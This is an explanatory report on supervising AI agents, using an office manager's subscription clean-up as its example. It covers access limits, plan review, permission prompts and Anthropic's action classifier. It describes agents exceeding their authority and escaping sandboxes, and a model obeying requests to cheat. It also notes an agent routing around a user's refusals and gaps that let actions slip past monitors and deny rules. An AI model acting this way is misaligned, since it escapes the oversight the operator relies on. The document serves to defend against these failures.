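A human assistant might refuse a dishonest request that an AI agent would carry out. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found that human agents obeyed 42% of requests for outright cheating in a die-roll task, while OpenAI's GPT-4 obeyed 93%. In a similar experiment on tax, the rates were 26% and 61%. The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

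Köbis and colleagues also tested warnings against cheating. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. For the subscription job, the manager could add, "Do not tell a vendor anything untrue or claim a discount we do not qualify for." This would also make it harder for the manager to claim ignorance later.

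### Limiting what the agent can reach

Instructions make an agent less likely to do something harmful, and limits on its access reduce the harm it can do if it ignores or misunderstands those instructions. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) similarly distinguishes how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. In Anthropic's view, better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as agents gain abilities and access.

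An agent's access to tools is also separate from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent with only a calculator could run all day without supervision and still have little power, while an agent with many tools might stop constantly to ask for feedback. The manager can therefore give the agent more autonomy where its access is limited.

Under the usual principle of minimum permissions, an agent gets only the access its job requires. Without such limits, a mistaken click or command can do anything the account is allowed to do. Chen and colleagues distinguish the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where somebody made it possible. If an agent closes the wrong account on Tuesday, the cause may be the administrator password it received on Monday. An agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS, which it could not have done without the power to delete.

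People are not very good at granting only the access a task needs. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a study in which a simulated assistant asked participants for personal data. About 90% shared information the task did not need in at least some scenarios, often because it seemed harmless or they assumed the agent needed it. Participants also withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that required them. Starting with almost no access and adding more when the agent gets stuck is probably safer than deciding on each request as it appears.

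A separate account for the agent makes this easier. If the agent uses the manager's own login, it has all the manager's powers, and the vendor's records may not show which of them acted. With its own login, the agent can have fewer powers, and the company can cancel that login without locking out the manager.

Email deserves particular care because many services let people reset a password through a link sent to their inbox. An agent that can read all the manager's email could get into accounts the manager never meant to share. The agent needs only the receipts, which the manager can forward to a separate mailbox.

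A spending cap, ideally enforced through a card with its own low limit, restricts what the agent can buy. It doesn't prevent deletions, and it may not stop the agent from making a long commitment. For example, a plan at $150 a month fits under a $200 monthly cap, but a one-year contract for it commits the company to $1,800.

A sandbox restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes one for Claude Code, its programming agent, enforced by the computer's operating system. It covers only the commands the agent runs on the command line, not the agent's file tools or its connections to other services. A sandbox like this could protect the files on the manager's laptop, but it would not stop the agent from closing an account through a separate connection to the vendor.

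Agents sometimes use access they should not have. Pochampally cites AuthorizationBench, a set of tests based on real cases, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure than under prompt injection.

Newer models may be better at staying within their limits. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. It could still escape, so the manager should keep passwords out of the agent's reach instead of relying on it to leave them alone.

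Finally, the manager can ask for drafts instead of final actions. The agent might write an email to a vendor but leave it unsent, or prepare a list of cancellations with a link to each page. The manager then takes any irreversible step and is shown the vendor's warning about deleted files, though this helps only if they read it. Completing a dozen cancellations at two minutes each adds 24 minutes, which raises the manager's time from 30 minutes to 54, still less than the two hours the work would take by hand.

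For the subscription job, the settings might look like this:

| Resource | What the agent receives | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A separate mailbox with forwarded receipts, and permission to write drafts but not send them | Reading client emails, using password-reset links, or writing to vendors unchecked |
| Company card | A downloaded statement, with no login to the card portal | Payments and changes to the card account |
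| Vendors' administrator pages | Its own view-only login, or a list of users that the manager downloads | Cancelling plans or removing colleagues |
| Client files | No access; the manager copies them to company storage before any cancellation | Losing the only copy |
| Accounting package | No login | Any change to the accounts |
| New purchases | No payment card | New subscriptions and annual contracts |

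With these settings, the agent can do most of the searching and comparing but cannot cancel anything. Some vendors may not offer a view-only login, in which case the manager would have to download user lists by hand and would save less time. If the agent's proposals prove reliable for several months, the manager could let it downgrade plans that are easy to restore, but continue to close accounts personally.

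## Reviewing the plan before work begins

Many agents can draft a plan and wait for the user's approval before they change anything. The plan gives the office manager a first chance to see how the agent has understood the request, and mistakes are easiest to correct at this stage. Deleting a line from the plan takes seconds, while restoring a closed account may take days and is possible only if the vendor still has the data.

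In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one programmer says that when a request is vague, it is important to read the plan before the agent does a lot of expensive work. Another finds code much less tiring to review when it follows their own specification. A third asks a second model to criticize the plan and says this improves the plan surprisingly often.

### What a plan contains

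*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined 85 plan files from ten open-source software projects. Of these, 54 listed the steps, 46 named the files or locations, and 40 covered testing. One project supplied 66 of the 85 files, so the figures mostly reflect that project's habits. Still, more than half the plans had no section on how to check the result, so the manager should check whether a plan includes one.

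Products differ in what users can do with a plan. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compares four coding agents and one spreadsheet agent. In all five, the user can switch on a planning mode, the agent can ask questions before it plans, and the plan shows progress as work proceeds. None lets the user run only part of a plan.

According to *Choose a permission mode*, a documentation page for Claude Code, the user can approve a plan in three ways or keep planning. The three approvals differ in how much the user will check afterwards, from reviewing every edit by hand to leaving the checks to an action classifier. In approving the plan, the user can therefore also set the level of oversight for the rest of the job.

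### Joint planning in Magentic-UI

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype in which the user and the agent write the plan together. It works as follows:

1. The user types a task and can attach files. A lead agent called the Orchestrator asks a question if the task seems unclear.
2. The Orchestrator drafts a plan, sometimes after searching the web or looking up an old plan. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it, such as one that browses or one that writes code.
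3. The user edits the steps directly, asks for changes in a message, or requests a new plan. The Orchestrator produces an updated version, and the two go back and forth until the user accepts it.
4. Work begins. The Orchestrator repeatedly assesses whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still makes sense.
5. If the plan no longer works, the Orchestrator writes a new one and needs the user's approval to continue.

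Accepting the plan does not approve every action in it, because a separate check can still stop the agent before an irreversible one.

Joint planning lets people add knowledge the agent lacks. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent plans to look for a laptop charger on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft sells the official one. Similarly, the office manager might know that the company buys its design program through a reseller, so the vendor's cancellation page is the wrong place to go.

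Twelve people tried Magentic-UI for an hour each. Seven edited plans before the work started, usually to add a personal preference. Four said the agent followed the plan faithfully, but three were disappointed that it had not incorporated their changes. Five found the plans wordy or thought single steps combined several ideas. One said they were "quite lenient on the plans" because the system was new to them.

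Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system on 162 benchmark questions, with a second model playing a user who had notes on how to solve each one. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9% with the simulated user. But this user could also help when the agent got stuck, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from planning.

### Whether people recognise a bad plan

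He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, ran a larger experiment with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now very old. One group could edit the plan, a second could correct each action as the agent carried it out, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

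The researchers asked whether participants trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They called a participant's trust "calibrated" if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted a plan with any lower rating. The ranges below cover the four groups.

| Task | Rating of the agent's plan (out of 5) | Calibrated trust in the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
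| Exchange currency | 2 | 11–27% | 0–13% |
| Repay a credit card | 3 | 11–21% | 66–78% |
| Book a television repair | 3 | 3–10% | 36–52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 80–97% | 75–95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 82–90% | 90–98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 75–85% | 3–23% |

Calibrated trust averaged about 50% in every group, whether or not people could edit the plan. Since three of the six plans were good, someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%.

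The measure is rather harsh on the participants, because it counted the credit card plan as flawed even though the plan led to a correct result about three times in four, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task is stronger evidence because its plan never worked unless somebody changed it. The plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. Even so, 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit the plan said they trusted it.

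Of the 121 people who could change plans, 104 changed at least one, but editing did not reliably help. On the currency task, editing raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the alarm task, where the plan was already good, it lowered the rate from 89–95% to 75–82%. People who took part in planning found the work more demanding and felt less confident about the plan, but they were no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

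The manager has some advantages over these participants, who were working on invented tasks for a small bonus. The currency flaw also depended on a technical rule they had just learned from a tutorial, whereas the manager knows the company and will have to live with the result. But the study gives good reason not to trust a plan just because it looks tidy. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

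### What a good plan cannot show

An agent can fail at a task even when its plan is right. He et al. examined 717 tasks whose plans had the top rating and found that 235 failed. In 48.9% of the failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as an amount or a date. In another 48.5%, it could not produce a valid action at all. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but the manager still cannot see them in advance. The step "Downgrade the design program" looks sensible whether the agent later selects the right account or one with a similar name.

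A short plan can also involve a lot of work. The median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used. One line of the manager's plan might cover 60 clicks on eight vendors' websites.

The agent writes the plan before it has seen most of the pages it will use, so the plan can't list options that appear only on those pages. A vendor may have dropped its free tier since last month, or the checkout page may have a one-year contract already selected. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, people were frustrated when an agent chose among several valid options without consulting them.

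People may not know their preferences in advance either. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) often did not mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent act against it. The manager could approve "replace expensive programs with cheaper ones" and object only after seeing the replacement.

Finally, the agent may not follow the plan. Some developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues assumed that it had done so, and five judged the output partly by how good the plan looked. An approved plan is useful for checking the work later, but it doesn't show what the agent did.

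### Whether planning prevents harm

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four oversight strategies with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategies, some of which relied on a plan, differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person.

Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much in stopping such actions once they became visible. Participants' accounts suggest that they needed to recognise when a decision was required, as well as have the right controls. No strategy scored best on every subjective measure, and the clearest differences were in trust, which varied with context.

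This makes sense if a plan mainly corrects the agent's actions and does little to help the person spot danger later. Reducing the number of problems is still useful. Suppose that without a plan, ten jobs in 100 involve a harmful action and the manager stops five of them. If planning reduces the ten to six and the manager still stops half, three get through instead of five. But if the manager relaxes after approving the plan and stops only one of the six, five get through, the same number as without a plan.

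### Why users reject more plans than permission requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible because plans arrive at a natural pause and users see far fewer of them than permission requests.

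But a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Suppose users object to 3% of the decisions in a plan, just as they object to 3% of single requests. If the objections are independent, a plan with 16 decisions would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.97^16) of containing at least one they dislike. Users would therefore object to plans more often than to single requests, even if they read both with the same care. Sending a plan back also takes little effort and doesn't always mean the plan is bad. Someone may keep planning because they have thought of something to add, as most of the people who edited plans in Magentic-UI did.

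Plans may also deserve approval less often than commands do. A plan is the agent's first guess at what a person wants, while most permission requests are for routine commands, often in work the person has already agreed to. If 39% of plans and 3% of commands were unacceptable, a reviewer who made no mistakes would produce these figures. People may also ask for a plan mainly when the task is difficult.

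Anthropic does not give users' reasons for rejecting plans, so its figures cannot distinguish between these explanations. Planting the same kinds of error in plans and in permission requests would help. Anthropic ran such a test for permission requests but reports none for plans. The currency task makes it seem quite possible that users approve plans uncritically, although programmers reviewing their own projects are likely to be more attentive than people paid to complete a stranger's errand. The 39% figure shows that people use plan review to change what the agent will do, but not how many serious errors they find.

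### A plan for the subscription job

Suppose the manager now lets the agent downgrade plans, but still closes accounts personally. The agent offers the six steps in the first column.

| Step in the agent's plan | What the manager should check | What should make the agent ask again |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List software charges from the receipts and card statement | Little, as omissions are easy to find later | A charge it cannot identify |
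| 2. Look up each program's users and last logins | Little, as the agent only reads | A page that demands more access than it has |
| 3. Mark programs with no login for 30 days as unused | **The rule itself**, which would include a program whose only user is on leave | A program with no login records |
| 4. Downgrade unused programs to free plans | **Which programs**, and what each free plan removes | A warning about lost data, a fee, a contract, or no free plan |
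| 5. List accounts for the manager to close | **Whether the list will show** who uses each account and what files it holds | Conflicting information about who owns an account |
| 6. Report the new monthly total | Whether the total is before tax and spreads annual fees over 12 months | A total that is still above $2,000 |

The plan's worst fault is that it has no step for asking the colleagues who use these programs. A missing step is easy to overlook when reading the steps that are there. The manager should add a step after the third in which the agent drafts a message to each program's users, and the agent should wait for their answers before downgrading anything.

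The last column follows *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, in which Chen, Liu and colleagues recommend a checkpoint when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the normal scope of the job. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that can make a new plan when a test fails, two pieces of software conflict or the scope changes. The manager should insist on approving any revised plan, as users of Magentic-UI do. It also helps to name things the agent will see on the page, such as "annual contract", instead of telling it to check with the manager if anything seems risky. The manager should add these conditions to the agent's file of lasting rules.

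The plan cannot name the programs that step 4 will downgrade until the agent has finished the first three steps, so better wording cannot fix step 4. The manager can instead make two requests, one for the research alone and a second for a new plan that names each program, its users, the saving and whatever the company would lose. The manager would then read "design program: one user, no login for 34 days, free plan keeps only the three most recent projects" instead of "downgrade unused programs", and could ask the designer before approving the downgrade. If reading the second plan takes another ten minutes, delegating the downgrades takes about 41 minutes instead of 31, still far less than the two hours they take by hand.

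## Approving actions one by one, or letting a second model decide

The manager has approved a second plan that names each program to downgrade. The agent still has to open pages, read lists of users and press buttons on several vendors' websites. Before each of these actions, the manager can answer a permission prompt, or a second model, called an action classifier, can allow or block the action in the manager's place.

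Anthropic made the classifier the default for many customers in August 2026, after it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did in a test. The test is good evidence about plainly dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about actions that are wrong only because of something the user knows, such as that a colleague is on leave.

### What a permission prompt offers

In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and four possible answers.

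| Answer | What happens |
|---|---|
| Yes | The command runs once |
| Yes, and don't ask again | The command runs, and the program saves a rule that lets similar commands run in later sessions on the same project |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | The command runs, and the classifier takes over |
| No | The command does not run, and the user can add a comment explaining why |

Two of the four answers reduce the number of later prompts, so a tired user can end many of the interruptions with one click.

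Users can also write their own rules. An allow rule permits a type of action, an ask rule always makes the program request approval, and a deny rule blocks the action. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad ban. Because the program enforces these rules, they are firmer than instructions to the model. But a command rule matches only the command's text. If a user bans commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a shared server, the agent could still run the command by inserting an option between "git" and "push".

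In the browser, the office manager would have a simpler set of choices, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*: allow everything on a website, allow one action, or deny it. If the manager allows everything on the design program's website so that the agent can read the user list, the agent may later change the plan there without asking again. It must still ask before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation, but cancelling a subscription is not on that list. The guide also says the agent may never make purchases or permanently delete files, whatever the user's settings. It does not mention closing an account whose vendor then deletes the files, so the ban may not cover that.

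### How users avoid the prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, although they reject 39% of plans. Since most commands are safe, the 97% figure alone is poor evidence of inattention. Users' settings are better evidence, because they show people choosing not to be asked. These are Anthropic's figures from June 2026:

| Setting or habit | Share |
|---|---|
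| Had written a rule allowing some shell (command-line) commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Had a rule nearly as broad, such as allowing any Python program | 43% |
| Had bypassed all prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of users with their own allow rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

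Some of these rules are sensible. Someone who runs the same tests 40 times a day gains nothing from approving each run. But a rule that allows any Python program lets the agent write a program that deletes a folder and run it without approval.

Bypassing prompts removes nearly every check, though deny rules still apply and a few actions still need approval. *Choose a permission mode* recommends bypassing prompts only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the rest of the computer. Anthropic does not report how many of the 25% of sessions ran in such an environment, so it is unclear how many of these users were taking a serious risk.

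Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many permission prompts. It gives people a reason to change their settings, but it also affects those who keep the prompts on.

### How practitioners decide what to allow

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The practitioners rarely tried to work out everything a command might do, and relied instead on quicker signs, such as the kind of action, whether it fitted the task, and how much of the computer the agent could access.

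| Request | Survey response |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | 98.1% more likely to allow it |
| Access with clear limits | 81.3% more likely to allow it |
| Deleting files | 69.2% less likely to allow it |
| An action that does not match the task | 67.3% less likely to allow it |
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% would never allow it |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% would never allow it |
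| Full administrator powers | 56.1% would never allow it |

These are reasonable rules of thumb, but they can fail when a harmful action looks ordinary. Downgrading the design program fits the manager's task, and nothing in the request indicates that the program's only user is away.

Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained, "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. People probably overstate their care, and the volunteers Salerno and colleagues recruited may have had unusually strong views about permissions.

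An agent may also interpret a refusal more narrowly than the user intended. After one interviewee refused several requests while debugging a program, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues want products to distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, if the manager refuses a click on "Cancel plan", the agent might reasonably draft a cancellation email instead. A comment such as "Keep this program; do not cancel it by any route" is clearer than a refusal alone.

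They also warn against products that learn a user's preferences from past approvals, because someone who clicked "Yes" 50 times to meet a deadline may not have meant to let the agent do the same thing tomorrow.

### Why standing rules did not solve the problem

People could avoid repeated prompts by making their decisions in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

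One group approved every action individually, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. People in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything individually and 14.5 points less than the group with model review. Its members answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they did not reliably save time when counting the time spent setting the rules.

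The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to them during the task. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 by hand and "allow" rules let through the other 15. People in this group also approved unrequested actions more often than those in the other groups. Yan's three designs differed in several ways, so the study cannot show why. People may have been less careful because they thought their rules already provided some protection.

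The manager can avoid part of this problem by choosing "never" for actions they have already ruled out for the agent. They have decided to close accounts themselves, so a prompt about closing one would only give them a chance to approve it by mistake.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic directly compared people with its classifier. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran in either case.

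The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
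| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person would have raised the classifier's catch rate by about half a percentage point, and only if that person answered every prompt.

People stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 (13.6%). They seem to have had particular trouble with the same commands as the classifier, so they would have been a poor backup.

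People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may have already been in the habit of approving prompts without reading them, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Showing people fewer prompts would probably help, but it would not make these testers good reviewers.

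Anthropic reports only catch rates from this experiment. The best published figure for the classifier's false alarms is in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff.

### How the classifier decides

In auto mode, Claude Code handles each action in a fixed order:

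1. The program applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. It sets aside allow rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, since these would let dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. It lets through most read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns of the block and looks for another way to do the job.

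In the version Anthropic describes, the classifier works in two passes. The first quickly decides whether to block an action and leans towards blocking. On its own, it missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. A second, slower pass therefore rechecks whatever the first one flags. This cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%, because the second pass sometimes allows a dangerous action that the first had correctly flagged. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in exchange for far fewer interruptions.

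The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's file of lasting instructions, and most of the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to approve a risky action. It also does not receive what the tools return, which protects it from prompt injection in a web page or file. But without those results, if the agent tries to delete a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier cannot check whether the agent found the job's name in a list or made it up.

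By default, the classifier blocks actions such as mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live systems, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can override many of these blocks by asking for the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, a request to overwrite a shared project's history authorises the agent to do so, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not.

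The classifier should never approve an action that matches a stricter "hard deny" rule, even if the user asks for it. The built-in rule covers sending private code, passwords or other sensitive data to an outside destination. To send such data anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own hard-deny rules.

Users can also state limits in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying", and the classifier will block actions that break them. But both the classifier and the agent can lose these limits when the program summarises a long session. *Choose a permission mode* recommends a deny rule for any limit that must stay in force.

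Claude Code starts showing approval prompts again after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes. If nobody is available to answer, as in some scheduled jobs, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

### The new default

From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another default. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. The latest version of *Choose a permission mode* says that interactive sessions in current releases of Claude Code start in auto mode by default, and that this is no longer limited to certain plans. Auto mode is also the default in the browser side panel that an office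 worker would use.

Many people will therefore see a notice but delegate approvals to a classifier without deliberately choosing to. They may also hear less from the agent, because auto mode encourages it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A question such as "Does anyone still use this?" might be more useful to the manager than a dozen requests to approve clicks.

### Evidence from real sessions and attacks

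Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade the harm in each one. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

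Users chose their own mode, so manual and auto users may have been doing different work. If people kept manual approval for risky jobs, manual sessions would contain more harm even if the prompts worked well. The figures also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not publish the numbers needed to rule this out.

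Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

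The results on unseen attacks are good evidence that the classifier really improved and had not just learned to recognise particular examples. As Anthropic itself says, the 7% miss rate is not an estimate for everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses. Outside tests, such as *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), have found higher miss rates under other conditions.

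### Dangerous commands and unwanted actions

Anthropic was studying its own product, which it wants people to leave running for hours. The testers worked on unfamiliar projects with nothing of their own at stake. People might read more carefully when their own files are at risk, or they might click even faster because the work is familiar. Still, the testers would have needed to catch six and a half times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier, so the classifier is probably better than the ordinary user at recognising a plainly dangerous command.

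Judging whether an action serves the user's goal is harder. In its earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one later.

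Yan's results also suggest that people do better on this kind of question. The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, so the group that approved every action individually must have blocked roughly 60%, and the group with model review roughly 54%. The reviewing model was not Anthropic's classifier, and the difference between the last two groups is too small to establish which was better. But the people did much better than Anthropic's testers. They faced only 18 prompts, about everyday matters such as spending and deleting, and they needed no technical knowledge to spot something they had not asked for.

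Suppose that in the subscription job, the agent is about to downgrade the design program, and the vendor's page warns that all but three projects will disappear. If the browser classifier has the same inputs as the one in Claude Code, it receives the manager's request to cut costs and the agent's click, but not the warning. It also has no information about the designer's parental leave, so the click appears to be exactly what the manager asked for.

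Anthropic's engineers call the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every action carefully. When Anthropic announced the new default, it still advised users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on). In its browser guide, it also advises people to watch closely when a task involves money, messages sent in their name or important files.

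Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that Anthropic chose to feature, so they are not a typical sample. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. One Gusto engineer uses auto mode for most work but checks each action by hand when changing production systems. He said, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Legal liability for a classifier's mistake is a separate matter. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

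The office manager could let the classifier review the research stage, in which the agent mostly reads, and switch to manual approval for the downgrades. But if each downgrade takes five clicks, a dozen would produce 60 prompts, and after 50 prompts the testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands. If the product allows it, the manager would do better to have the agent prepare each downgrade and ask only before the final click, which would leave 12 prompts.

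The wording of those prompts also matters. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether and how the user can reverse an action. The manager has almost nothing to judge if the prompt is "Allow click on Confirm?", but has a reason to stop if it is "Downgrade the design program? It has one user, and all but the three latest projects will be permanently deleted."

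## Watching the work and stepping in

The manager's agent now stops before the final click of each downgrade. It takes hundreds of other steps without asking, and the manager can watch them or do something else. Watching helps only if the manager can recognise trouble and stop the agent before it does lasting damage.

### What the manager can see and do

An agent typically shows a trace of its steps while it works, with short explanations and sometimes screenshots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that this material is dense, arrives quickly and comes from several parts of the system, some of which change or disappear as the agent works.

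If the manager pauses the agent, the program around the model stops carrying out the model's tool calls. A pause cannot undo a click that the vendor's website has already received. The manager can also redirect the agent with a message such as "Skip the design program", which the model reads before it chooses its next step, or take over the browser, finish a delicate page by hand and return control. After a takeover, the agent needs a new screenshot because the page has changed since its last one.

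A user can also tighten supervision partway through a job. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a user in a Claude Code terminal session can press Shift+Tab to switch from auto mode back to manual approval.

The agent's explanations are the easiest part of the trace to read, but they don't reliably show what it is doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how developers use a second model to review an agent's actions and written reasoning. The institute's tests indicate that several properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. A person who reads only the explanations has even less information than the second model. If the trace reads "Downgrading an unused program", the manager still has to check which account is open and which button the agent is about to press.

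### A warning has to arrive in time

Watching can prevent a harm only when:

time to notice + time to understand + time to stop the agent < time until the irreversible step

Suppose the vendor's page warns that all but three projects will disappear, and the agent clicks "Confirm" six seconds later. A manager who is watching the whole time but needs five seconds to notice the warning, ten to understand it and two to press pause will be 11 seconds too late.

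Shi and DiFranzo likewise argue that a checkpoint that appears after a payment, a sent message or a changed record "records consent too late". They also warn that a detailed record of an agent's actions can become a substitute for control over them. A complete trace of the deletion would help the manager explain the loss to the client, but would not restore the files.

Making the agent wait before the final click gives the manager as long as they need instead of six seconds. This need not cause many interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A model judged reversibility, and almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often undo a change. Irreversible actions probably make up a larger share of the subscription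 job.

Watching the agent live is more useful for catching mistakes that build up slowly. If the agent is comparing prices in the wrong currency, or has spent 20 minutes looking for a free plan that does not exist, the manager has time to notice and redirect it.

### Interruptions and questions

A user has to notice a problem to interrupt an agent, but the agent can also notice one itself and ask a question. Anthropic compared interruptions and questions in Claude Code, measuring the work in turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so a user who looks away briefly may well find that the turn has ended.

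In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also asked more often than users interrupted it. A model grouped the reasons for both kinds of stop, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Why users interrupted Claude |
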